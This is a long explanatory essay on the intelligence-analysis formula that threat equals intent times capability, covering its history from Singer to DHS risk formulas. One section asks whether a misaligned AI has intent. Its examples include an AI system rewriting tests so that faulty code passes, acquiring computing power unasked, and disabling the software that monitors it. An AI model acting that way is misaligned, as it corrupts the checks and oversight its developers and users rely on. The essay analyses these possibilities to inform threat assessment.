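# Threat as intent times capability, and whether a misaligned AI has intent in that sense

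## What does it mean to say that threat is intent times capability?

In intelligence and defense analysis, a threat is someone who intends to do harm and is able to do it. Analysts often express this as a formula, threat equals intent times capability. A country with a large army and no quarrel with its neighbor does not threaten that neighbor, and neither does a furious exile group with no weapons or money. The political scientist J. David Singer published the formula in 1958, and officials still use it to explain their work. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Stephen Burt, a Canadian defence intelligence official, told a parliamentary committee that for Burt's organisation "threat is a combination of intent and capabilities."

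Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence and surprise attack, gave the plainest version of the model in the spring 1998 issue of *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. He wrote that a threat consists of capabilities multiplied by intentions, and that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero." *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a doctoral thesis on how American, British and Australian agencies judged terrorist groups, opens with that sentence, then argues that the model is too simple for such groups.

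### The terms

Capability is what an actor can do if it tries. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines it as the "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective," and adds that an adversary's capability is its ability to attack with a particular method. A group that can build a car bomb may be unable to make a nerve agent, so it has a separate capability score for each.

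Intent is what an actor aims or plans to do. DHS calls it "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective," and then notes that the word often refers to the likelihood that an adversary will carry out a course of action. A state of mind differs from a forecast of behavior, and the difference causes many problems when the actor is an AI system. It seldom does with human adversaries, because people who plan attacks have minds, and forecasts of their behavior are based on what they think and want.

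On these definitions, an actor can be an adversary without being a threat. DHS says that an adversary may intend harm but lack the capability, while a threat has both. A threat must also be a threat to someone. Vandepeer calls this party the "referent" and lists four things about a state that an actor can threaten: its population, territory, government and interests. A threat score therefore applies to a particular actor and referent together, and the same navy can threaten one neighbor while protecting another.

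A hazard is something that can cause harm without anyone intending it, such as a flood or, in DHS's example, a badly maintained storage tank. In the lexicon, a threat differs from a hazard in being directed at something. But the lexicon's main entry for "threat" covers natural occurrences as well as people, which would make an earthquake a threat. The formula makes sense only for the narrower meaning, because an earthquake has no intent to estimate. The UK government's *About the National Risk Register*, a page introducing Britain's public list of national dangers, similarly separates accidents and natural hazards from threats posed by "malign actors who seek to do us harm".

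### Why the factors multiply

We can score intent and capability from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as any actor has) for three actors: an ally with strong armed forces, a hostile group with no weapons, and an armed rival that is somewhat hostile. The scores are arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Actor | Intent | Capability | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed ally | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
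| Hostile group without weapons | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Armed rival, some hostility | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

Adding intent and capability gives badly wrong results here. The ally and the unarmed group score close behind the rival, and if the rival's capability were 0.5, both would score higher than the rival, at 0.9 against 0.8. A government that planned this way would spend heavily on defending itself against its allies. Multiplying gives the ally and the unarmed group a score of zero, which leaves the rival as the only threat of the three.

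Multiplication fits when harm requires several conditions at once, because the absence of any one prevents the harm, just as a zero makes the whole product zero. In an example from DHS, an attack on a facility succeeds only if someone attempts it, the guards fail to stop it, and the security equipment also fails. If the chance of an attempt is 5 percent, and the chances that the guards and the equipment fail during an attack are 10 and 30 percent, the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 percent.

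In the same example, a natural disaster, with a chance of 20 percent, can also wreck the facility. Either an attack or a disaster would be enough on its own, so the two chances do not multiply, and the overall chance of damage is 20.12 percent. If every potential attacker gave up for good, the threat from attackers would fall to zero, but the chance of damage would fall only to 20 percent. A zero from the threat formula means that no one is both willing and able to attack, but it does not guarantee that the facility is safe.

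The arithmetic is exact on one reading, where intent is the chance that an actor attempts an attack and capability is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is then the chance of a successful attack. But the chance of success depends partly on the defender's locks and guards, and so on vulnerability, a weakness in the threatened party that lets a threat do harm, which DHS counts separately. In practice, few people compute anything. Vandepeer treats the two factors as a framework for organizing a judgment and does not claim that analysts apply the model as mathematics. Other rules would serve that purpose nearly as well. Betts's sentence commits an analyst only to a threat of zero when either factor is zero. An analyst who took the smaller of the two scores would also get zero for the ally, zero for the unarmed group and a positive number, 0.3, for the rival.

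The product does, however, help in comparing remedies. A government facing the armed rival can reduce capability, through arms control or sabotage, or intent, through diplomacy or deterrence. Halving either factor halves the score, from 0.24 to 0.12. But taking 0.1 off the rival's capability lowers the score to 0.21, while taking 0.1 off its intent lowers it to 0.16. A cut in one factor lowers the score by the size of the cut times the other factor, so a cut of a fixed size does more when made to the smaller factor. If one factor is already zero, reducing the other achieves nothing, so disarming the ally would use up resources without changing the score.

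*The origin of threat assessment*, a short post by Greenhough, a former defense-sector analyst, uses the end of the Cold War as an example of threat falling to zero because intent did. When the Soviet Union fell, the perceived threat disappeared, though nobody had removed the capability. A score of zero reached this way lasts only as long as the estimate of intent behind it. The same is true of the armed ally in the table. If its true intent is 0.1 rather than 0, its true score is 0.09, and the error matters more the better armed the ally is. Intent is also harder to assess than capability. Burt told the Canadian committee that capabilities "are a lot easier to deal with than intent ..."

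### Goals that nobody specified

The actors so far have been people and groups of people, and weapons have counted only as part of an actor's capability. Analysts don't score the intent of a rifle. The way developers make AI systems gives some reason to treat them differently from rifles, even though an AI system that a company has built in one's own country at first seems to belong in the same category.

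Developers train a large AI model, whereas programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. The developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that start out more or less random. Training then repeats one cycle a huge number of times. The network produces an output, a scoring procedure grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have earned a better grade. Early on, the grade usually measures how well the network predicts the next piece of a text. Later, human raters, another model or an automatic check grade whether the system gave a helpful answer or completed a task.

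Training produces a system with dispositions, meaning regular ways of acting in given circumstances. The developers chose the examples and the grading, but they did not write the dispositions and can only partly infer them from the trained weights.

A trained system can differ from what its developers wanted in two ways. One is that the grading can reward behavior they did not want. Suppose developers want working programs, so they train a system to repair faulty ones and grade it on whether the repaired program passes its tests. The system can pass by fixing the fault or by rewriting the test so that nothing fails it. If the grading procedure does not detect the rewriting, training strengthens it just as it strengthens honest repair.

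Better grading does not fully close the other gap, which concerns what a system learns from cases where it behaved correctly. One system might be disposed to do what its user asks, and another to do whatever would earn a high grade. If every training case rewards doing what the user asks, the two behave identically throughout training, and the developers cannot tell from the training record which one they have made. The difference appears only later, in a situation where doing what the user asks would not earn a high grade. Training can also favor an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. A system that does its tasks better with more computing power may become disposed to acquire computing power in general, even when no one asked it to.

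"Pursue" here means only that the system acts in ways that tend to bring a result about, and tries another way when the first one fails. Whether that counts as intent is a separate question, but it is enough to show how a system can steer toward something that no person specified, without sabotage or malice by its makers.

Such a system is usually called a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals or behavior depart from what its developers and users intended. The term covers minor cases, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, and more serious ones, such as a system that disables the software monitoring it. It does not cover an AI system that faithfully helps a criminal or a foreign army. In that case a human supplies the intent and the system adds to that person's capability, so the formula applies without change.

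A principal is the person, group or state on whose behalf an agent acts. A spy's principal is the service that sent the spy, and an AI assistant's principals are usually its developer and its user. But if the assistant pursues something that neither of them wanted, and no outsider has tampered with it, it is acting for no principal.

### Zero, or an adversary nobody sent

To apply the formula to such a system, we need values for its capability and its intent. Evaluators can in principle measure capability by testing what the system can do. But if it scores 0.9 for some harmful act, such as breaking into computer networks, we still need a value for its intent.

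One answer is that software has no state of mind, so its intent score is 0 and the threat is 0.9 × 0. The threat stays at zero even if the next model scores 0.95 on capability and the one after it 0.99. Analysts also give the armed ally an intent score of zero, but they base it on treaties, deployments and decades of conduct, and they would revise it if the ally began massing troops on the border. The software's zero follows from a view about what kind of thing can have intent, so nothing the system did would change it.

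The other answer is that a system has intent in the sense the formula needs if it reliably steers toward an outcome against the wishes of the people running it. Then even a low intent score of 0.1 yields a threat of 0.09, and the threat grows with every gain in capability. Unlike a foreign adversary, though, this system runs on domestic computers, with access its own operators gave it. Nobody sent it, so there is no foreign government to protest to and no general staff whose plans a spy could steal.

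The choice between these answers matters because governments divide responsibility for hazards and threats among different bodies. The statutes that set the tasks of intelligence agencies, which Vandepeer quotes as they stood in 2011, use language similar to the formula. American law defined foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations and persons, along with international terrorist activities. Australian law directed its collection agencies toward people or organisations outside Australia, and British law toward persons outside the British Islands. A misaligned system trained domestically does not clearly fit any of these categories. If it counts as a hazard, it is a matter for the developer's engineers, safety regulators and emergency planners, but if it counts as a threat, there is a case for involving security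 services, and perhaps for changing what the law allows them to examine.

The classification also affects how officials measure the danger. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of non-malicious risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The guide lists the evolving impact of artificial intelligence as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and officials assess chronic risks by a separate method.

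Intentional threats and accidental hazards also need different remedies. DHS describes deterrence as instilling "fear, doubt, or anxiety" in an adversary, which can't work on a leaking tank. Repairing the tank fixes the problem, but a barrier around one government building may only move an attacker to the building next door. DHS calls this "threat shifting" and classifies risks by whether they adapt in this way. Adaptive risks include threats that humans cause intentionally, because people can change their behavior in response to countermeasures. Non-adaptive risks come from natural and technological hazards, which do not. An AI agent that finds a way around a safeguard is a technology that adapts, and the 2010 lexicon has no category for that combination.

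## Where did the formula come from, and what was it for?

Soldiers and intelligence analysts compared what an enemy could do with what it meant to do long before Singer wrote the two as a product. But under the early manuals, officers were to assess only the enemy's capabilities, not its intentions.

### Capabilities without intentions

Edwin Schwien, a US Army major who taught at the staff college at Fort Leavenworth, published *Combat Intelligence* in 1936. According to Bigelow, a US Army command historian, Schwien wanted commanders to base their plans on their mission, their own capabilities, the enemy's capabilities and the terrain. Schwien left out the enemy's intentions because trying to determine them was dangerous, since the signs can mislead.

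Schwien had attended the French war college, and a French officer, Bernis, had argued for the same approach two years earlier in *Le Service de Renseignement* (1934). Bernis compared two methods. An officer using the method of intentions picks out the one maneuver the enemy means to carry out and plans against it. An officer using the method of capabilities lists every enemy maneuver that could upset the plan, groups them into a few broad cases and prepares for each.

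One of Bernis's examples is the battle of Guise, in northern France, in August 1914. The French Fifth Army was retreating, with the German Second Army close behind. Within twenty-four hours the German commander, Karl von Bülow, formed four plans, and the French commander, Charles Lanrezac, went through three as new orders arrived. A German officer who knew Lanrezac's plan at some point that day would have had about one chance in three of predicting the maneuver that followed. The Germans expected the French to keep retreating and were surprised when they stood and fought.

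In the Franco-Prussian War, the Germans planned their maneuver of August 16, 1870 on the assumption that the French commander, Bazaine, intended to retreat to Verdun. More than sixty years later, Bernis reported that historians still doubted whether Bazaine had any intention at all that day. Bernis also thought the method of intentions encouraged wishful thinking, because a commander anxious to complete a mission comes to believe that the enemy intends whatever would let the mission succeed.

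This advice suits wartime. Once two armies are fighting, nobody doubts that the enemy intends harm, so we can set intent at 1, and threat then equals capability. A commander may not know which maneuver the enemy will choose, but a careful one can prepare for several. In peacetime, however, the main thing a government needs to know is whether another state intends any harm.

### From enemy armies to the Soviet Union

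British intelligence began to assess political intentions only gradually. The historian Michael Goodman, whom Vandepeer quotes, describes it as a purely military discipline from 1909 until the Second World War, with a slow change beginning in the mid-1920s. A British paper on Germany's military situation already covered both intentions and capabilities in 1928.

After 1945 the Soviet Union became the main subject of such papers. In August 1947 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces assessments for the British government, issued *Soviet Interests, Intentions and Capabilities*. The paper covered the Soviet economy and capacity to wage war, the general policy by which Soviet leaders hoped to achieve security, and Soviet interests and intentions in each region of the world. The Committee's annual surveys of the Soviet Union later ran to seventy pages. London sent them to Washington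 word for word, which helped keep the two countries' analysts using the same terms.

American officials used the same two headings in 1950. NSC-68, the April policy paper that urged President Truman to build up American forces, compared Soviet intentions and capabilities with American ones. In November the CIA issued NIE-3, a national intelligence estimate titled *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. It was meant to estimate both, and in particular the date by which the Soviet Union might be ready for a general war.

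American and British analysts broadly agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about intentions. Matthew Perl, whose comparison Vandepeer reports, traced the disagreement to their methods. The Americans assumed Soviet intentions from their interpretation of Communist ideology, while the British considered several kinds of evidence, including what the Soviet government had actually done. If Soviet leaders behaved cautiously for ten years, the British method would lower the estimate of hostile intent, but the American method would not, because the ideology had not changed.

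Meanwhile the older military doctrine survived inside the CIA. In the January 1956 issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, Abbot E. Smith, a historian who worked on the agency's estimates, explained that the CIA had begun with no doctrine of its own and had borrowed the idea of enemy capabilities from the armed forces. For national intelligence, Smith defined a capability as a course of action that a foreign nation could take and that would affect American security if taken. He thought predicting what a nation will do was useful but "dangerous", and that it depended partly on luck and divination. He considered listing what a nation can do closer to a science, and a skill that people could be taught.

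Smith also distinguished gross capabilities, which ignore any opposition, from net capabilities, which allow for it. "The USSR has the capability to launch general war" states a gross capability, because it leaves open whether such a war would be suicidal. Policymakers needed to know net capabilities, but the armed forces objected when intelligence officers tried to judge how American forces would perform. As a result, Smith wrote, no national estimate described how a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would probably fare against the defenders. A reader who used gross capabilities in the formula would have overestimated the threat, perhaps by a lot.

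Analysts had to consider intentions again when they chose which capabilities to leave out. A large country can do far more than any document can list, so Smith's colleagues dropped a capability if they judged that the country was unlikely to use it, or that its use would barely affect American security. The first test requires a judgment about intent. A reply to Smith's article, *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, made the same point from the military side: an intelligence officer should give the commander a list of enemy capabilities and, where the evidence allows, the relative probability that the enemy will adopt each one. By the mid-1950s, analysts were weighing what an adversary could do by how likely it was to do it, which is most of what the formula requires.

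### Singer's equation

Singer published *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in March 1958. The equation in it reads:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Vandepeer credits Singer with putting an established way of thinking into a memorable form and bringing it into public debate. The equation's result is a perception and its two inputs are estimates, so every term describes something in the mind of the government that feels threatened.

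Capability has to be estimated because governments hide their weapons programs, and because the number of tanks a country owns is a poor guide to how well its army would fight. Intent has to be estimated because a government may conceal its plans, may not have decided yet, or may change its mind later. In the last two cases, even a complete record of its leaders' thoughts would not show what it will do.

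Suppose two governments each have a capability of 0.8 and a true intent of 0, meaning that neither intends to attack. Each estimates the other's capability correctly but puts the other's intent at 0.5, so both perceive a threat of 0.4. Singer's equation describes this situation correctly because it is about perceived threat, and the two governments do fear each other. If both respond by raising their capability to 0.9, the perceived threat rises to 0.45. If each also takes the other's new weapons as a sign of hostility and raises its estimate of intent to 0.6, the perceived threat rises to 0.54, even though the true intent of both is still 0.

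That cycle is the dilemma in Singer's title. In *Tensions, Political Settlement and Disarmament* (1970), Singer wrote that some reciprocity between military capabilities and international tension "would be difficult to refute". The hard part was breaking the cycle, and Singer called the question of which comes first an "old chestnut". Those who wanted to reduce tension first could argue that no government gives up its weapons while it thinks its rival is hostile. Others could reply that arms had to be reduced first, because a government will keep thinking its rival is hostile as long as the rival's missiles are pointed at it.

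The multiplication does not settle which factor to reduce first, since bringing either to zero brings the perceived threat to zero. Singer chose to start with the weapons. According to Greenhough, the 1958 paper concludes that states should hand their weapons over to the United Nations instead of dismantling them or putting them to other uses. Starting with weapons makes sense if the aim is to change estimates, because a rival can check whether a missile is in a UN depot far more easily than whether a government has become friendlier. But tension would still be a problem, because a government that expected its rival to hide a few missiles would hesitate to hand over its own.

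Governments never adopted the custody plan, but the equation spread without it. Greenhough learned it while working as a defense analyst, as the adage that threat equals capability times intent, and only later came across Singer's paper. Like the adage, Betts's 1998 version, in which a threat "consists of" the two factors, leaves out perception and estimates. Vandepeer thinks it would be impossible to work out how much Singer influenced this, since the agencies were already using the two factors to judge threats. An analyst doing that job has no reason to write "perceived" in front of every conclusion. For example, Australia's 1971 strategic review was describing Indonesia, rather than Australian fears, when it called Indonesia very unlikely to develop "a capability or intention" to mount a serious attack in that decade.

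The change makes errors harder to see. For the two governments that fear each other, Singer's equation gives 0.4 and the later formula, with the true values in it, gives 0. Both are right, because Singer's equation measures perceived threat and the later formula measures actual threat. But analysts don't have the true values, and one who puts estimates into the later formula gets 0.4 and reports the perceived threat as the actual one. If the analyst based the estimate of intent partly on the other side's weapons, the result also counts those weapons twice.

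Greenhough compares the equation with a standard measure of risk, the probability of an event multiplied by its impact, and treats threat and risk as more or less interchangeable. The two are only partly alike, because intent and capability help determine how probable a successful attack is but don't measure how much damage it would do. A group certain to break a window and a group certain to destroy a city could get the same score, unless the analyst defines capability separately for each kind of attack.

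### How governments estimate intent

Political scientists after Singer spent much of their effort on how governments make their estimates and why they so often get them wrong. Robert Jervis did the most influential work. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) proposed that leaders fit new information into their existing beliefs, and that they tend to see other states as more hostile, centralized and coordinated than they are. A border incident started by a nervous local commander then looks like part of a plan made in the capital. In Singer's equation, these tendencies raise the estimate of intent, and they can lead a government to infer intent where there is none.

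Trouble can also arise without error. In 1950 John Herz named the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less secure, so that they arm in turn. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that its severity depends on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. If a country can protect itself with fixed fortifications, which plainly cannot be used to invade anyone, it can become safer without frightening its neighbors. But if the only useful weapons are ones that work best in a surprise attack, peaceful and aggressive states will buy the same weapons, and their neighbors cannot tell them apart by looking at their arsenals.

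In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis separated mistakes about a state's predispositions from mistakes about its situation. Observers may know that a government dislikes war and still fail to foresee that it will attack, because they do not realize how cornered it feels. A fixed intent score would miss this, since what an actor is disposed to do varies with its circumstances.

Klaus Knorr, in a 1976 essay on threat perception, also treated a threat as something observers infer from incomplete and ambiguous evidence. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt used perceived threat to explain how states choose their allies. He named four sources of threat: a state's total power, how near it is, how much of its power is offensive, and how aggressive its intentions appear. After 1945, Western European countries allied with the United States, although a theory based on power alone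 would predict that they would side with the weaker Soviet Union. In Walt's account, they did so because the Soviet Union was closer, had large armies suited to invasion, and seemed more aggressive.

Three of Walt's four sources concern what a state can do to a particular neighbor, so an analyst could count them as capability if the score is specific to that neighbor. But Walt did not multiply the four sources. An increase in any of them makes a state more threatening, and no single source is necessary for a threat. On this view, a very powerful state next door may cause alarm even if its intentions seem harmless, partly because intentions can change faster than borders or armies.

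*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) is the most detailed study of how governments judge intentions. For it, Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Yarhi-Milo defined political intentions as an adversary's foreign policy plans toward the status quo, and sorted them into three kinds. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power. A status quo state wants only to keep its position. An opportunistic state would like more power and may have plans for getting it, but will not act on them while the likely losses look high.

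The formula fits opportunistic states poorly because their intent to attack rises with their relative capability. If such a state's neighbor disarms, attacking becomes easier, and plans the state had shelved become worth carrying out. An analyst who scores intent and capability separately and then projects only capability forward will underestimate the threat from such a state.

Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers reach their judgments. In the first, they look for actions such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organization. A state with hostile plans would be reluctant to give up something it needed for an attack, but it could easily make friendly speeches, so observers learn little from speeches. In the second, they look at military capabilities, especially changes in them, such as a unilateral cut in forces. Yarhi-Milo's own explanation,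 the selective attention thesis, is that what observers look at depends on who they are. Political leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence organizations rely on counts of weapons, because they have spent years learning how to collect and interpret them.

The cases were American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. They fit the selective attention thesis better than either of the other two theses. Meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz that Soviet aims had changed. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who saw the same Soviet concessions, remained unconvinced. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister,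 also gave weight to his personal impressions of Adolf Hitler, so face-to-face contact does not guarantee a good estimate.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whose judgments were correct, because that would require knowing what the adversaries' leaders intended at the time. The study therefore does not show whether leaders or intelligence services estimate intent better. It does suggest that when a president and an intelligence agency disagree about another state's intentions, they may be looking at different evidence. When an agency infers intent from weapons, the two halves of the formula are no longer independent, because the intent score partly measures capability.

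### Team B

An argument over Soviet missiles in 1976 shows how much can depend on that inference. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, allowed a panel of outside experts to write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic objectives, with access to the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel, which became known as Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had directed the drafting of NSC-68 in 1950.

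Both sides could see that the Soviet Union was building large numbers of accurate missiles, but they disagreed about what the missiles were for. Many American strategists believed that neither country could win a nuclear war, and that additional missiles were therefore of little use beyond a certain point. An analyst who assumed that Soviet planners thought the same way would explain the buildup as caution, or as an effort to catch up. Team B accused the government's analysts of making that assumption without noticing it. Its report drew on Soviet military writing, Russian history and Communist doctrine, and concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were building the forces to do so.

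Team B had a fair complaint. Counting missiles does not show what their owners want them for, and an analyst who fills that gap with American assumptions is still estimating intent, but without examining the estimate. However, Team B's method had the weakness that Perl found in the American papers of 1950, which is that it treated ideology as settling the question of intent, so little that the Soviets did could change the answer.

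Team B's view of intent also affected its view of capability. The panel had no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound. But because it was sure that Soviet leaders badly wanted such a system, it suggested that they might have deployed one without American intelligence noticing. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. Team B was inferring capability from intent, while the government's analysts were at risk of doing the reverse. Either inference counts a single belief twice when intent is multiplied by capability, which makes the score look better supported than it is.

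### War that no government intends

Both sides in 1976 were arguing about what Soviet leaders wanted. The Joint Intelligence Committee had already considered how a nuclear war might begin when nobody wanted one. In February 1962, between the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, it assessed the likelihood of war with the Soviet Union up to 1966. Vandepeer quotes the paper from Peter Hennessy's history of the period, *The Secret State*.

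By then each side kept some of its nuclear forces ready for immediate launch. The Committee saw a risk, "however remote", that a mechanical or electrical fault would launch a missile. It also saw a risk that a person would launch one through a misunderstanding, without their government intending it. In the second case, the person means to fire, but the state they act for does not intend a war. An analyst estimating the state's intent would have correctly found no intent to start one.

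The Committee treated war by miscalculation separately, and assumed for this purpose that Soviet leaders would act rationally. It described three ways such a war could start. One side might misjudge what the other would find intolerable, wrongly believe that the other had lost the will to use nuclear weapons if pressed too far, or fail to foresee what would follow from the policies of a third country with which it was associated. In each case governments do decide to fight in the end, but they had no such intent earlier, when an analyst would have needed to find it.

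Others had raised the problem earlier. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), a RAND paper by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, listed the accidental outbreak of war among its topics. Pool's *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961) described a common view among arms control writers that unstable weapons could create a danger of war "regardless of anyone's desires". These writers had in mind weapons that were powerful but easy to destroy on the ground. Their owner would have a reason to fire them before losing them, and the other side would have a reason to destroy them before they could be fired. Two governments that both preferred peace might then each decide to strike first for fear that the other was about to. The Committee's paper is notable because it came from a body whose main job was to estimate Soviet intentions and capabilities.

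Singer's equation can account for some of this, because a government in a crisis perceives a threat and may attack as a result. The later formula, applied to actual intent and capability, cannot account for the danger from a faulty circuit. If intent is 0 on both sides, the threat is 0 however many missiles are on alert, even though the chance of an accident increases with that number. To take an invented figure, if the chance of an accidental launch were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in thirty years would be about 26 percent, and the formula would still give a threat of 0.

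Deliberate attacks and accidents also call for different remedies. To deter a deliberate attack, a government wants its missiles ready to fire at short notice and wants the other side to know it. But that readiness leaves less time to discover that a warning is false. To reduce the danger of accidents, governments can put locks on weapons, take some off alert and make it easier to talk to each other. In 1963, the year after the Cuban crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct communications link for use in emergencies. The link did not reduce either side's arsenal, and it would have been useful even if each had been certain that the other wanted peace.

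## How do intelligence and defense bodies use it today?

Armies and intelligence agencies still define a threat by intent and capability. Agencies that also plan for floods, accidents and equipment failures use larger formulas that include these two factors, and one American agency has written a separate procedure for harm that nobody intends.

### Who counts as a threat

In US Army manuals, "the threat" usually means an opponent. The 2019 edition of *ADP 3-0*, the Army's main manual on operations (the latest edition is from 2025), defined a threat as any combination of actors, entities or forces with both the capability and the intent to harm American forces, national interests or the homeland. This can include a person, an armed group, a state or an alliance. "Entities" need not mean human beings, but an entity must have intent to count as a threat.

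The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13*, a manual on the use of information in war, describes how small advantages can slow "threat decision making" and how forces can attack a threat's ability to exercise command and control. Such an opponent has commanders whom an attacker can confuse, delay or cut off from their troops.

When several American military services plan an operation together, their intelligence staff follow a four-step procedure called joint intelligence preparation of the operational environment. They define the area that matters, describe how its terrain, weather, politics and other conditions affect operations, evaluate the adversary, and work out what the adversary might do. They then tell the commander the adversary's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one. The most dangerous course depends mainly on what the adversary can do, so identifying it is close to what Bernis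 wanted in 1934. To pick the most likely course, the staff also have to judge what the adversary wants. They don't multiply the two judgments together, so the commander still hears about an unlikely but disastrous attack that might otherwise be overlooked because of its low score.

Civilian planners also consider both intent and capability. CNA (2025), an American research organization, advises officials who manage the aftermath of attacks to understand first which actors have "the intent and ability to harm the US", and then which targets and means of attack those actors might choose.

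British officials rate the likelihood of a terrorist attack on a five-level scale, from low to critical. According to the Cabinet Office's *Threat Levels*, they consider current intelligence, recent events and what they know about terrorists' intentions and capabilities, and this information "may well be incomplete". ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice site, adds timescale to the list. The levels cover Islamist, extreme right-wing, left-wing, anarchist, single-issue and Northern Ireland-related terrorism. In autumn 2026 the level was severe, meaning an attack is highly likely, according to the banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

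A terrorist threat in this sense needs no foreign sponsor and no organization. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances were increasingly "tipping into terrorist intent", and that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old in Britain, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. McCallum treated grievance as short of intent, so a person can be full of hatred without yet being a terrorist threat. He also discussed the possibility that extremist groups will use AI to develop biological weapons, in which case the intent would still be human.

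Australia has a five-level scale too, from "not expected" to "certain". When the government introduced it in 2015, "probable" meant that agencies had credible intelligence of individuals or groups with both the intent and the capability to attack in Australia. The government lowered the level to "possible" in November 2022 because, according to Mike Burgess, who heads the domestic security service ASIO, fewer extremists intended to attack in Australia than in 2014. The government raised it back to "probable" in August 2024, and Burgess said this meant a better than even chance of an attack, or of planning for one, within twelve months.

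Burgess's figure is a forecast, not a description of anyone's state of mind. Officials in both countries use intent as evidence of how likely an attack is, and they publish the likelihood. When the actors are people, officials have few other ways to estimate this, because terrorist attacks are too rare and too varied for past frequency to be much of a guide. With other good evidence of what an actor would do, they could in principle produce the same kind of forecast without settling what the actor intended.

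### Adding opportunity and vulnerability

Some analysts, especially in cybersecurity, count opportunity as a third factor. A skilled and hostile hacker in a prison cell without a computer has intent and capability but no way to use them. If we score the hacker's intent at 0.8, capability at 0.9 and opportunity at 0.05, the threat is their product, 0.036. If release from prison raises opportunity to 0.5, the threat rises tenfold to 0.36, although the hacker is no more hostile or skilled than before.

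An analyst could count opportunity as part of capability and get the same total, but scoring it separately shows who can change it. Defenders often control opportunity because it depends on access, meaning the data, tools, networks and permissions that a system or person has been given. A company can't easily remove a hostile employee's intent or skills, but it can cancel the employee's password.

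DHS defines vulnerability as a physical feature or way of operating that leaves a target open to exploitation "or susceptible to a given hazard", so the term covers storms as well as attackers. In calculations, it is the probability that the target's protection fails if an attack or hazard occurs. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) uses the flood defenses of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina as an example. Water rose higher than the levees in some places, while other levees collapsed at water levels they were supposed to withstand because the soil beneath them was weaker than the engineers had expected. A planner who had considered only water rising over the levees would have underestimated the city's vulnerability, even with a perfect forecast of the storm.

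### Risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence

The usual formula in homeland security combines these ideas:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Consequence is the effect of the event if it happens. DHS commonly measures it by deaths and injuries, economic loss, damage to an organization's ability to do its job, and psychological effects. Including it accounts for how much damage an attack would do, which the threat formula leaves out.

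For a deliberate attack, DHS generally estimates threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts one, and says that this estimate "accounts for both the intent and capability of the adversary". For any other hazard, DHS estimates threat as the likelihood that the hazard occurs. An analyst therefore has to know what kind of source is involved before choosing a definition. Under the second definition, a source with no intent can still have a high threat score.

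The formula puts attacks and natural disasters in the same units. In the DHS example from earlier, the chance of an attempted attack is 5 percent, and the chance that the guards and the equipment both fail is 3 percent. If losing the facility would cost $10 million, an illustrative figure that is not in the DHS example, the expected loss from attacks is 0.05 × 0.03 × $10 million, or $15,000. The chance of a natural disaster that wrecks the facility is 20 percent, and nothing in the example would stop it, so the expected loss from disasters is $2 million. On these numbers, the owner should worry far more about natural disasters, which is hard to see from a threat assessment that covers only adversaries.

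Capability is harder than intent to assign to a single term in the risk formula. A group with better explosives is more likely to attempt an attack, because it expects to succeed, and more likely to succeed if it tries. The first effect raises the threat term and the second raises the vulnerability term, so an analyst can count the same explosives twice. Critics of the formula have raised this objection, among others.

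Different measures also reduce different terms. Deterrence lowers threat by making an attempt less likely, vehicle barriers lower vulnerability, and a city that can recover quickly suffers smaller consequences. The definitions are also used by people who don't do these calculations. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, uses the lexicon's wording for risk, threat and vulnerability in course material.

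Some methods drop the threat term. CARVER, a checklist for ranking possible targets, lets a user prioritize attack scenarios by vulnerability and consequence alone. This appeals to companies that assume only the government knows who might attack them, and it means they don't have to estimate anyone's intent. But an attack that no known adversary could carry out may rank near the top, because the target is weak and the damage would be great.

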